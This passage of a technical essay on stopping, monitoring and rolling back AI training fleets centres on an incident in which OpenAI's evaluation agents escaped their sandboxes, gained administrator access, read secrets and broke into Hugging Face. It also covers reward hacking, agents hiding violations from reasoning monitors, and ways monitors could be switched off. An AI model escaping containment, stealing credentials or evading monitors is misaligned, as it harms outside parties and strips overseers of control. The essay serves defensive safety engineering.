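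| Host sensors | Escapes from a container, programs gaining administrator rights | Harm done with ordinary rights, or on someone else's machine |
| Decoy credentials | An agent trying a login that no task requires | An agent that never finds the decoy, or recognizes it |
| Automated reading of reasoning and actions | Plans, and cheating that breaks no technical rule | Anything the agent leaves out or disguises |

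Network monitoring detected OpenAI's agents scanning for open services on 27 June, and identity monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. But OpenAI reports no alert of its own from 8 to 13 July, when agents were attacking Hugging Face through the package server, which was meant to fetch things from outside.

Operators also need to monitor incoming traffic. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that it misconfigured a hacking test, making the task impossible. The model then wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. A security alert caught the attempt, which did no damage.

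A decoy credential is a login that the operator plants where an agent might look. No legitimate task needs it, so an alarm from a decoy is rarely false. OpenAI's agents tested the credentials they found and shared the working ones, so a few decoys on the package server would probably have caught some of the agents early. OpenAI is now adding tripwires like this, along with more host sensors and automated probes that check whether the alarms work.

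Agents may also target the monitoring itself. The secrets they read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but an agent that has them might be able to switch a sensor off. An operator should therefore treat a sensor that stops sending data as an alarm.

### Reading what agents write and do

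Language-model agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several organizations, recommends investing in this kind of monitoring but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile. OpenAI's agents were often open in their reasoning about what they were doing. One that had copied a hidden program wrote to itself, "We exfiltrated package, but allowed?"

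OpenAI monitors its agents in stages because having a powerful model read every trajectory would take a lot of computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes lightweight detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more capable systems, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four automated layers before a person gets involved. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

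Adding layers cuts false alarms, but it also makes the system more likely to miss harmful rollouts. Suppose there are three layers, and each flags 1% of the harmless rollouts it sees and 90% of the harmful ones, passing only those to the next layer. Of 3 million harmless rollouts a day, the first layer flags 30,000, the second 300 and the third 3. Together the layers catch only 73% of harmful rollouts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Three false alarms a day is optimistic, because a harmless rollout that one layer flags will probably trigger the next layer too.

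Operators can't avoid the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases by tuning the monitor. AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### What OpenAI saw, and what it did

A team at OpenAI had an early warning when it noticed the message board in late May. But when the package server failed in July, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

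On 27 June, the security monitoring tool flagged the scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but scanning may well look normal in a hacking test. Agents had taken administrator control of the server on the evening of 26 June. Their first confirmed use of their own add-on programs to run commands there came on 29 June, and a pause on the 27th would probably have prevented it.

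The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought the server down. This time responders found the unauthorized administrator account and the add-ons. OpenAI's timeline includes three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. An attempt succeeded about 35 hours later, so OpenAI would have had that long to act if it had treated the failures as an alarm.

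On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server arrived at 12:03 UTC. The worst of that day's damage inside OpenAI came afterwards:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of a host machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
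| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs | 5 h 34 min |

Stopping everything took much longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work involving this family of research models had stopped, but it later found one more checkpoint in light use and shut it down on 29 July. To stop every copy, an operator needs a current list of which checkpoints are running and where. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

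In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. The May and June warnings failed for different reasons. In May the information didn't reach the right people, a problem that better detection would not have fixed. In June the right people had a fairly accurate picture and decided to continue.

### The 30-minute rule

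OpenAI has since adopted a rule aimed at the second kind of failure. The company tries to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the responsible teams at any hour. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

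This reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they had found an explanation for the alert, but that explanation confirmed the alert was real. Under the new rule, they should have paused the run if the alert counted as severe. On 19 July, a pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

Half an hour is little time for an investigation but a long time for a large fleet. At 3 million sandboxes a day, the number that start in 30 minutes is

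3,000,000 / 48 = 62,500.

If one rollout in 10,000 is harmful, about six more harmful ones begin while the team is deciding. The number could be far higher, because a genuine alert suggests that something has changed for the worse. Rollouts already running also continue. If issuing the alert also takes its full 30 minutes, the total doubles to 125,000 sandboxes. Agents got their relay working in 49 minutes on 26 May, so OpenAI could have met both new deadlines and still been too late.

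For severe alerts, then, software should pause the agents at once, and people should use the 30 minutes to decide whether the pause should continue or spread. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

Pausing need not destroy much work, since DeepSeek's rollouts already survive a pause at each weight update. A pause also preserves the sandbox's state for investigators, which killing the rollout might not. Some rollouts will fail on resuming because a login or connection has expired, but this is a minor drawback.

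### How much evidence a stop needs

Pausing the whole fleet for half an hour loses about 2% of a day's training. Even an excellent automated reader that wrongly flagged only one rollout in 100,000 would raise 30 false alarms a day. If each alarm paused the whole fleet for half an hour, the fleet would be idle for up to 15 hours a day. Pausing only the flagged rollout would barely affect training.

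An operator can make this comparison for a stop of any size. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as a needless pause, the operator should pause even when there is only a 1% chance that the alarm is real. Nobody can say exactly how much worse a break-in at another company is than a needless pause, but this calculation shows why "probably a false alarm" is a poor reason to continue.

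The thresholds below are one way to apply this. They are judgment calls, and an operator would need to adjust them after seeing how often each alarm misfires.

| Event | What software does at once | What people decide within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The reader flags one rollout, or the filter blocks repeated connections | Pauses that rollout | Nothing, unless such events become more common |
| An agent writes to a shared service or uses a credential it was not given | Pauses every rollout in the cell | Whether to pause the whole training run |
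| An agent uses a decoy, escapes its container, or gets traffic out of a sealed cell | Pauses the training run and then closes its network | Whether to pause the fleet |
| Severe events occur in two cells, or the sensors go quiet | Pauses the fleet | Whether the alarm was false |

An operator who wants at most one needless pause of the whole fleet a month needs a trigger that misfires less than once in 90 million rollouts. No automated reader is likely to be that accurate alone, so the largest stops in the table depend on stronger evidence.

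Even so, operators can tolerate more false alarms than they might think. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. That is as much time as 672 false alarms that each stop training for half an hour, or nearly two a day for a year. Human attention may be a tighter limit than lost training time, because people who get paged every night for nothing will start to assume the next alarm is also false.

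### Tests made with hindsight

OpenAI has tested some of its safeguards against records of the July break-in. It says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also tried its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout tested.

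By then, however, OpenAI had tuned the reader to detect exactly these kinds of behaviour. The result does show that the misbehaviour was detectable, but it is weaker evidence of how the reader would handle a kind nobody has seen. A fairer test would use a version of the reader frozen before the incident, or new attacks designed by people who don't know how the reader works.

In July, OpenAI already had such readers on many of its main training runs, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. Paging someone would not have stopped anything by itself. The decision on 27 June shows that an alert can reach the right people without leading to a stop.

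The same caution applies to the finding that production software and instructions can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI designed that test after the incident, around the behaviour it had just seen, and the word "can" suggests that the reduction was not always so large. Adding clear limits to an agent's instructions is still one of the easiest measures available. But roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If a 100-fold reduction applied evenly, about seven would remain, and one agent had been enough to find the way into Hugging Face's servers and share it.

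### Training agents to hide

It is tempting to use the monitor for training as well, by taking away reward whenever it finds a violation. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues that this can backfire when the monitor is imperfect. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let *a* be the chance that an honest agent passes a task, *b* the chance that a cheating agent passes, *d* the chance that the monitor catches the cheating, and *P* the penalty. With a reward of 1 for passing, cheating pays if

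*b* − *dP* > *a*.

On an impossible task, *a* is 0, and if cheating always works, *b* is 1. With a penalty of 2, a careless cheat that the monitor catches 80% of the time earns 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 on average, while a discreet one caught 10% of the time earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The learner therefore shifts the agents from the careless cheat toward the discreet one. The operator sees fewer violations and may conclude that the agents have become more honest.

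A larger penalty helps only while *d* stays high enough, and training can lower *d*. The paper also argues that separate safety training may not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell the two settings apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them.

Google measured something like this by accident when a training run's penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage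 in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

If those solution features track the actual number of hacks, hacks rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that looked for telltale words would have shown a large improvement.

This was one small run, not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about them in the first run. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

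Using the monitor only to stop rollouts, and never to score them, reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If the operator drops every stopped rollout from training, discreet cheats still earn full reward while careless ones earn nothing. Giving stopped rollouts a low score again penalizes agents for what the monitor detects. An operator can instead base penalties on actions recorded in outside logs, leave the reasoning unscored, and keep at least one monitor completely separate from training. If the scoring monitor finds less and less cheating but the separate one shows no such decline, agents are probably learning to hide it. Repairing impossible tasks also helps, because it raises *a* and gives honest work a chance to compete with cheating.

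The separate monitor may become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, partly because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests of leading models, that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

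### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites, and on 18 November 2025 many of them began showing error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a settings file for its bot-detection software. The software could accept at most 200 entries and crashed when it received more.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, and engineers began investigating a minute later, but they took almost three hours, until 14:24, to stop the bad file from spreading. They spent most of that time diagnosing the problem. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes from a partly updated database, so some files were good and some were bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack because this pattern looked more like one than like an internal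 fault, and because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. They also spent much of the first hour and a half trying to fix a storage service whose failures were only a symptom.

A rule that lets people wait until they understand an alarm would have worked badly in Cloudflare's case. Cloudflare could have halted all automatic releases of settings within minutes, without knowing which one was at fault. This might have left the network stuck with a bad file, but it would have ended the confusing cycle of recovery and failure. Similarly, a training operator could pause the agents and freeze new weights, tasks and settings as soon as a severe alarm sounds. One advantage the operator has over Cloudflare is that pausing a training run doesn't take anyone's website offline.

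A severe alarm should stay on until a person clears it. If it clears itself whenever the signal returns to normal, an agent that probes for two minutes and then goes back to its task will never keep it on for long.

Cloudflare's debugging tools used so much processing power on the errors that they slowed the network further. A layered monitor has a similar weakness, since its most resource-intensive investigators get the most work when many agents misbehave at once. A full investigation queue should also count as an alarm.

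Cloudflare's remedies for the outage include adding more switches that can turn off a feature across its whole network. During the outage, most customers could not log in to change their own settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that had failed.

### Facebook's outage and an independent stop control

A switch is no use to people who can't reach it, as Facebook found on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command meant to check the capacity of the network linking Facebook's data centres, and it disconnected all the data centres instead (Facebook, 2021). An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

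An automatic safety measure then spread the damage. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw themselves if they lose contact with the data centres, which makes sense when one location has a fault. But the whole network was down, so every location withdrew at once and Facebook became unreachable. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* notes that outsiders first saw a DNS failure, though the fault had started elsewhere.

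Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres through either the normal network or the separate emergency one, and many of their repair tools needed DNS, which was down. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook considers that delay worth accepting for better day-to-day protection.

A fleet's stop control should therefore not depend on the network, login system or cluster it has to stop. Facebook's case understates the problem, because nothing on its network was trying to keep the engineers out. OpenAI's agents had administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July, and agents with that much power could disable any stop control that ran inside it. An independent control might cut the cluster's network at equipment the agents can't reach, or shut off power to the machines. The expiring network permission suggested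 earlier would also work without anyone logging in, provided the system that renews it is outside the cluster.

Facebook's difficulty with security is easier to avoid here, because the control only has to stop the fleet. Someone who misuses it can waste training time but can't steal data or release an agent. So the operator can give it to several people on every shift and let any one of them use it alone, while keeping much stricter rules for restarting the fleet.

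Facebook's recovery went fairly smoothly once its engineers got in, because they had long practised taking whole data centres offline, although they had never practised losing the network that connected them. A training operator should rehearse stopping the fleet with its usual logins and network unavailable, and count what is still running. Such a count might have revealed the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

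## Rolling back weights, training data, environments and outside effects

Pausing the agents prevents further harm but doesn't undo harm already done, much as CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its faulty update did little for computers that had already crashed. Rolling back an ordinary web service mostly means running the previous version of a program again. A training operator has more to undo, because harmful rollouts may have changed the weights, entered the training data, left files on shared machines and affected people outside the company.

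| What to roll back | How | How far this can reverse the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Load an earlier checkpoint | Fully, if the checkpoint predates the harmful tendency and the operator finds every model made from later ones |
| Training data | Remove trajectories from queues and stored datasets | Fully for future training, but models that have already learned from them don't forget |
| Environments | Discard sandboxes and rebuild shared services | Usually, though leftovers are easy to miss |
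| Outside effects | Compensating actions | Only partly, once somebody has seen or used the result |

At Google, a team that suspects an error in a new release rolls it back before investigating. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) warns against the temptation to write a quick patch instead, because people make mistakes under pressure and may make things worse. In training, the equivalent of a quick patch is to keep the current weights and start penalizing the harmful act. This preserves the recent training and may be good enough for a minor bad habit. But the agents may only learn to hide the act, and they keep anything else they learned along with it.

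### Choosing a checkpoint

A file of old weights isn't enough to continue training from the same point. The learner also contains an optimiser, which decides how far to move each weight and keeps running averages of the directions in which it has recently been moving them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, use a common optimiser, AdamW, with a setting that carries over 90% of this average at each step. Suppose an operator loads old weights but leaves the current average in place. It still counts for 90% at the next step, 81% at the one after, and so on:

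0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9.

The restored weights therefore move roughly nine more steps in the direction training was taking when the operator stopped it, which may well be what the operator wanted to undo. Saving the optimiser's averages with every checkpoint avoids this.

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. The first known harmful act happens at step 1,210 but isn't detected until step 1,460. The last checkpoint before the act is from step 1,200, and restoring it loses 260 steps of training, or about five and a half days if each step takes half an hour. The operator also has to discard unfinished rollouts from later versions of the policy, or the learner will train the restored weights on the bad policy's behavior.

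Rolling back to step 1,200 may not be enough, because a policy can have a harmful tendency long before it shows up in a rollout. If each step uses 8,192 rollouts and one rollout in a million is harmful, the first harmful one appears after 122 steps on average, with a 5% chance that it takes more than 366. The policy could easily have been as dangerous at step 1,100, and perhaps as early as step 850. Going back to step 800 would be safer but would discard 660 steps, or nearly two weeks of training.

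Before rolling back the weights, the operator can test the saved checkpoints by running each one a few thousand times in a sealed replica on the task that led to the act. This should reveal the tendency much faster than running the usual mix of tasks. If the tendency only grows during training, the operator can start with the middle checkpoint and keep halving the range. Searching the 25 checkpoints from step 0 to step 1,200 this way takes at most five tests.

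There may be no clean checkpoint to roll back to. The out-of-bounds probing that OpenAI measured rose during a run, so an operator may have to accept a checkpoint with a tolerable rate of probing. The monitor that measures this rate may also be less reliable on later checkpoints. When Wong and colleagues trained a small model against one automated judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34%. Logs from outside the sandbox are a safer basis for comparing checkpoints.

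Repeating the lost steps with the same tasks and scoring may teach the model the same behavior again, but data from the bad run can help prevent this. Wong and colleagues took three runs in which the model had learned to cheat and used the outputs to train a probe, a small program that detects cheating from the model's internal activity. When they repeated those runs with the probe penalizing the cheating it detected, the model did not learn to cheat or to disguise its activity from the probe in any of them. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the model began to disguise its activity. Wong and colleagues consider repeating runs too expensive for most companies, but an operator who has rolled back has to repeat the steps anyway. However, three runs of a small model are weak evidence, and an asynchronous fleet can't reproduce the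 original data order exactly.

### Models made from the bad one

Companies often use one model to train another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten specialist models into a single student. The student generates its own answers and is trained to bring its word choices closer to those of the relevant specialist. If a specialist is found to have a harmful behaviour, restoring an earlier version of it does not change the student. An operator would also have to clear the central buffer where DeepSeek stores some of the specialists' intermediate calculations.

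Finding every affected model requires a record of which models started from each checkpoint and which learned from its outputs. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and of the models derived from it. It moved their checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations, and began changing the keys that protect them, but it didn't find the last checkpoint still in use until 29 July. Restricting access to the bad weights is better than deleting them, since investigators need them to find out when the tendency began.

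### Deleting, zeroing or penalizing a harmful trajectory

Harmful trajectories may be in the learner's queue or in datasets saved for later models to imitate. The saved ones are easy to overlook because they often have high scores. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes an impossible task that called for an invalid tool. An agent could still pass by reading the database behind the service, and a filter that keeps every passing trajectory would save this one as a good example. The Occamy team therefore applies the same checks to stored data as to live training.

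A few examples of cheating in the training data can be enough to make a model cheat during later reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write about 16,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, passed by cheating, for instance by making the test always report success. Six of the eight smaller models in the study had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. After training to imitate the saved solutions and then reinforcement learning, two of the six cheated in 80 to 90% of attempts at their peak, while another stayed near zero.

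Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. Models given 5% cheating examples started cheating later than those given 10 or 20%, but one of the three models tested ended up cheating about 80% of the time whatever the share. Deleting only some of the cheating examples may therefore delay cheating without preventing it.

If a harmful trajectory is still in the queue, the operator can delete it, give it zero reward, or penalize it with a reward of −1. The table shows how each option would affect training, using advantages calculated with the group-relative method described earlier for two groups of eight agents. In the first group, one agent passes honestly, one passes by breaking into a server, and six fail. In the second, the task is impossible, and one agent breaks in while seven fail honestly.

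| Treatment | Break-in (solvable task) | Honest pass | Each honest failure | Break-in (impossible task) | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| Delete it | None | +0.86 | −0.14 | None | 0 |
| Zero reward | −0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.875 | +0.125 |

Deleting break-in episodes from the training data teaches the model neither to break in nor to avoid it. Giving them zero reward scores them the same as honest failures, so on an impossible task, where every honest attempt fails, the model again learns nothing. Of the three options, only a penalty gives breaking in a lower reward than failing honestly.

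A penalty works only as well as the monitor that triggers it. Wong and colleagues trained a model on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the test function. The model earned 3 points for passing and half a point for code that compiled. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in every run. It still cheated in most runs when flagged answers lost 3 points, a penalty that only cancels the reward for passing and so resembles the zero-reward option. A smaller penalty did not help. Larger ones suppressed more cheating, but in the harshest setting 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers while the model altered its internal activity to evade the probe.

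Deleting flagged answers removed the incentive to evade the probe, but models still learned kinds of cheating that the probe had always missed. Deletion didn't help when the monitor was a language model, so it isn't a reliable fix.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports better results with penalties, which lowered the reward and kept cheating near zero in all three runs. Building the monitor's verdict directly into the learner's objective worked at first, but most runs using this method failed later, and by step 720 the monitors no longer flagged known cheats at their original thresholds.

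A reasonable policy is to penalize acts recorded in outside logs, such as a firewall's, because an agent can't influence those records through what it writes. When the only evidence is a monitor's reading of a trajectory, the operator should delete the trajectory instead. Stored examples for imitation have no reward to lower, so the operator has to delete those too. Investigators should keep a restricted copy of everything.

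Deletion can also bias the remaining training data. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that restarting interrupted answers from scratch makes a model favour short answers, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. If 1% of running rollouts are interrupted each minute, about 90% of ten-minute rollouts finish, but only about 37% of 100-minute rollouts do. Deleting harmful trajectories could similarly remove more of the hard tasks and long attempts, where agents at OpenAI were more likely to misbehave. Where possible, the operator should repair the task and run it again.

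### Leftovers in shared services

Sandboxes are the easiest part of the environment to roll back, because the operator can throw them away. DeepSeek can also save a sandbox's disk as a snapshot and start new sandboxes from it. But *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically sound snapshot may contain bad work, so the latest isn't always the right one to restore. OpenAI's agents wrote their first stray file to the package server on 20 April, 11 weeks before the company rebuilt it. Restoring any backup from those 11 weeks could have brought back material that agents had left there.

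Restoring an old copy can also destroy legitimate work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then tried several ways of undoing the agent's change. Restoring the whole file erased the other person's work in all eight tests. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when the edits were on the same line. Restoring a shared package server can likewise erase packages that other teams have added since the copy was made.

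Rebuilding OpenAI's server on 6 July erased the agents' message board but left the weights unchanged. Within three days, agents on the research model, which had trained while the first board existed, started a new one. This suggests that the habit was stored in the weights and survived the rebuild, but it isn't proof, because an agent had invented the first board without any such example. Running a checkpoint from before May on a sealed copy of the rebuilt server would help test this.

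Deleting the accounts that agents have created isn't enough if the agents can still get a signing key, so the operator has to replace the key too. On 19 July, agents on a different model found key material in the package server's cache, and with it they could sign new administrator passes whenever they wanted. Other agents had obtained access tokens on 9 July that were valid for a year. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The company then began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

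An operator should clean the shared services before loading the old weights, or the restored agents may find the same notes. The old weights also have to work with the cleaned-up environment. Hilton describes how a program can fail after a rollback because engineers have since changed its database layout. A checkpoint from step 1,200 could similarly depend on a tool that somebody replaced at step 1,300, so each checkpoint needs a record of the tools and sandbox images in use at the time.

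### Resuming without doing things twice

Some recoveries follow an interruption rather than a harmful act. DeepSeek's scheduler can take chips away from a training job at any moment, and in earlier versions of its system the program that ran the agent stopped with the job while the sandbox survived. Suppose the agent has completed 40 commands but the training system's saved record stops at command 30. Resuming from that record would rerun commands 31 to 40 on a machine where they have already taken effect. This is harmless if the commands only list files, but rerunning a command that places an order could place a second order.

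To prevent this, DeepSeek keeps an ordered log of every command and its result. After the interruption, the platform returns the recorded results for commands 31 to 40 instead of running them again, then resumes execution at command 41.

The log helps only if the agent issues the same commands again. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restored agents inevitably issue different ones, which software that looks for duplicates can miss. DeepSeek probably avoids much of this by also saving each word fragment as the model generates it, so the model continues from the same text. A machine can still fail after an action takes effect but before the log records it. Huang and colleagues explain that since V4.1, DeepSeek has run the agent's program in separate containers that survive the interruption, so the training job reconnects to them and no longer needs the replay.

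Replaying results in this way prevents a second effect but does not undo the first. After a rollback to step 1,200, the new agents attempt the tasks again and could repeat any live action. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for error recovery, treats restoring a saved state and replaying what followed as separate operations, because a replay can diverge, for example when a command depends on the network. The operator should therefore repeat the lost steps with live services switched off, or check each outgoing request against a record of what the agents sent the first time.

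### Compensating people outside

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever made the change must be able to write it back alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Stealing a password fails the last condition immediately. They also classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are irreversible according to their draft labels. When one author reviewed 148 of the labels with AI assistance, he agreed with only about half, and nearly all his changes rated the tools as harder to reverse.

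OpenAI began to remedy the attack on Hugging Face only after much of the damage was done. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face discovered the break-in and announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, nine days after the first commands, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at another company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Replacing a credential prevents further use of the old one, but it does not retrieve data that agents have already copied.

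Operators should notify people before they know everything that happened, because an early warning is more useful than a complete one. This requires knowing whom the agents affected. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that led to it, so that someone who later finds a bad record can trace its consequences. Such tools are rare, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

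Some researchers have tried to automate compensation. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that prepares a compensating action for each step of a task in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. Another system, STRATUS, has an "Undo Agent" that works backwards through a list of executed actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating action, and the model may make one up. After a harmful rollout, people or ordinary programs should do the cleanup, rather than a model with the same weights as the one that caused the harm.

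### Holding actions back

Delaying an irreversible action is more dependable than trying to compensate for it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that collects an agent's outside actions and releases them only after checking the task as a whole. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a similar system and tested it against the alternatives. Their agents had to send emails or similar messages to a real server, and the researchers made the task go wrong in five ways, such as a failed tool or a timeout. Each method had 500 chances to send a message it should have withheld.

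| Method | Unwanted messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix, with the message wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages it should have sent, so Atomix did not reach zero by blocking everything. Two older techniques also reached zero but needed more custom code for each tool. Checkpoints did much better when the aim was only to finish the task. On customer-service tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed, replaying from a checkpoint gave a clean result 53% of the time and Atomix 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

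A training operator could use the same idea to hold every outside action until the rollout has ended and a monitor has reviewed it. The monitor could then catch harmful actions before they took effect, at least those it recognizes. But an agent that needs a real reply before it can continue would get stuck. The tests also covered only accidental faults, with no agent trying to get around the gate. As Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge, Atomix controls only the calls that pass through it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server meant for software packages, which a gate on their email tool would not have detected.

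### GitLab's data loss of January 2017

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts code for software teams, accidentally deleted the live data from the main database while trying to repair its standby copy. According to GitLab's public postmortem, the standby could not be used to restore the data because engineers had already emptied it for the repair. The regular backups were missing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing, and the mail system had rejected the warning emails. GitLab recovered using a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken about six hours earlier for a test, and it permanently lost the database changes made since then.

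A learner could write a checkpoint every 50 steps for months before anyone tries to load one and finds that the optimiser's averages are missing. The operator can test for this with little compute by loading a checkpoint on spare machines, training it for ten steps on the same trajectories as the original run, and checking that the weights come out nearly the same. Hilton suggests that a team that hasn't rolled back for a few weeks should do so for practice while the current release is working well. For a training operator, the drill should include rebuilding the package server and tracing one marked trajectory through every dataset that might contain a copy.

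At least one set of checkpoints also has to be stored where the agents can't change or delete it. GitLab lost its data by accident, but OpenAI's agents had administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July and might have been able to delete any backups stored there.

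## Restarting in stages, and who answers for the decision

After an operator restores a clean checkpoint and cleans up the shared services, someone still has to decide when the agents may act again. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations too early on 7 July 2026. It had repaired the package server but had not understood what the message board implied about the model.

### What to show before a run resumes

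A harmful act outside the sandbox requires both a policy that attempts it and infrastructure that lets it succeed, so the operator should look for a cause in each. One way to do this is to rerun the task that led to the act in sealed copies of the system, using four combinations of policy and infrastructure.

| | Old infrastructure | Repaired infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at the time of the stop | Does the act recur? | Does the repair hold against this model? |
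| Restored weights | Does the model still try? | Is the planned combination safe? |

If the act never recurs when the old weights run on the old infrastructure, the operator probably hasn't found the cause. If the restored model still attacks the old server, the rollback hasn't removed the tendency, and safety depends entirely on the repair. On 7 July, OpenAI in effect tested its repair against the unchanged model on a live system.

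OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover investigations of this kind. According to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, researchers should, under the guidelines, look for the cause through ablation or resampling. In an ablation, they remove one suspected ingredient of training and see whether the behaviour still develops. In resampling, they rerun an agent many times from the same point and count how often it takes the same step.

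Testers then have to attack the repair, and a few thousand attempts are not enough. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the 3/*n* rule still allows a success rate of one in 1,000. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 tries as hard as the testers did. A fleet with 3 million rollouts a day could then have

3,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 3 break-ins a day.

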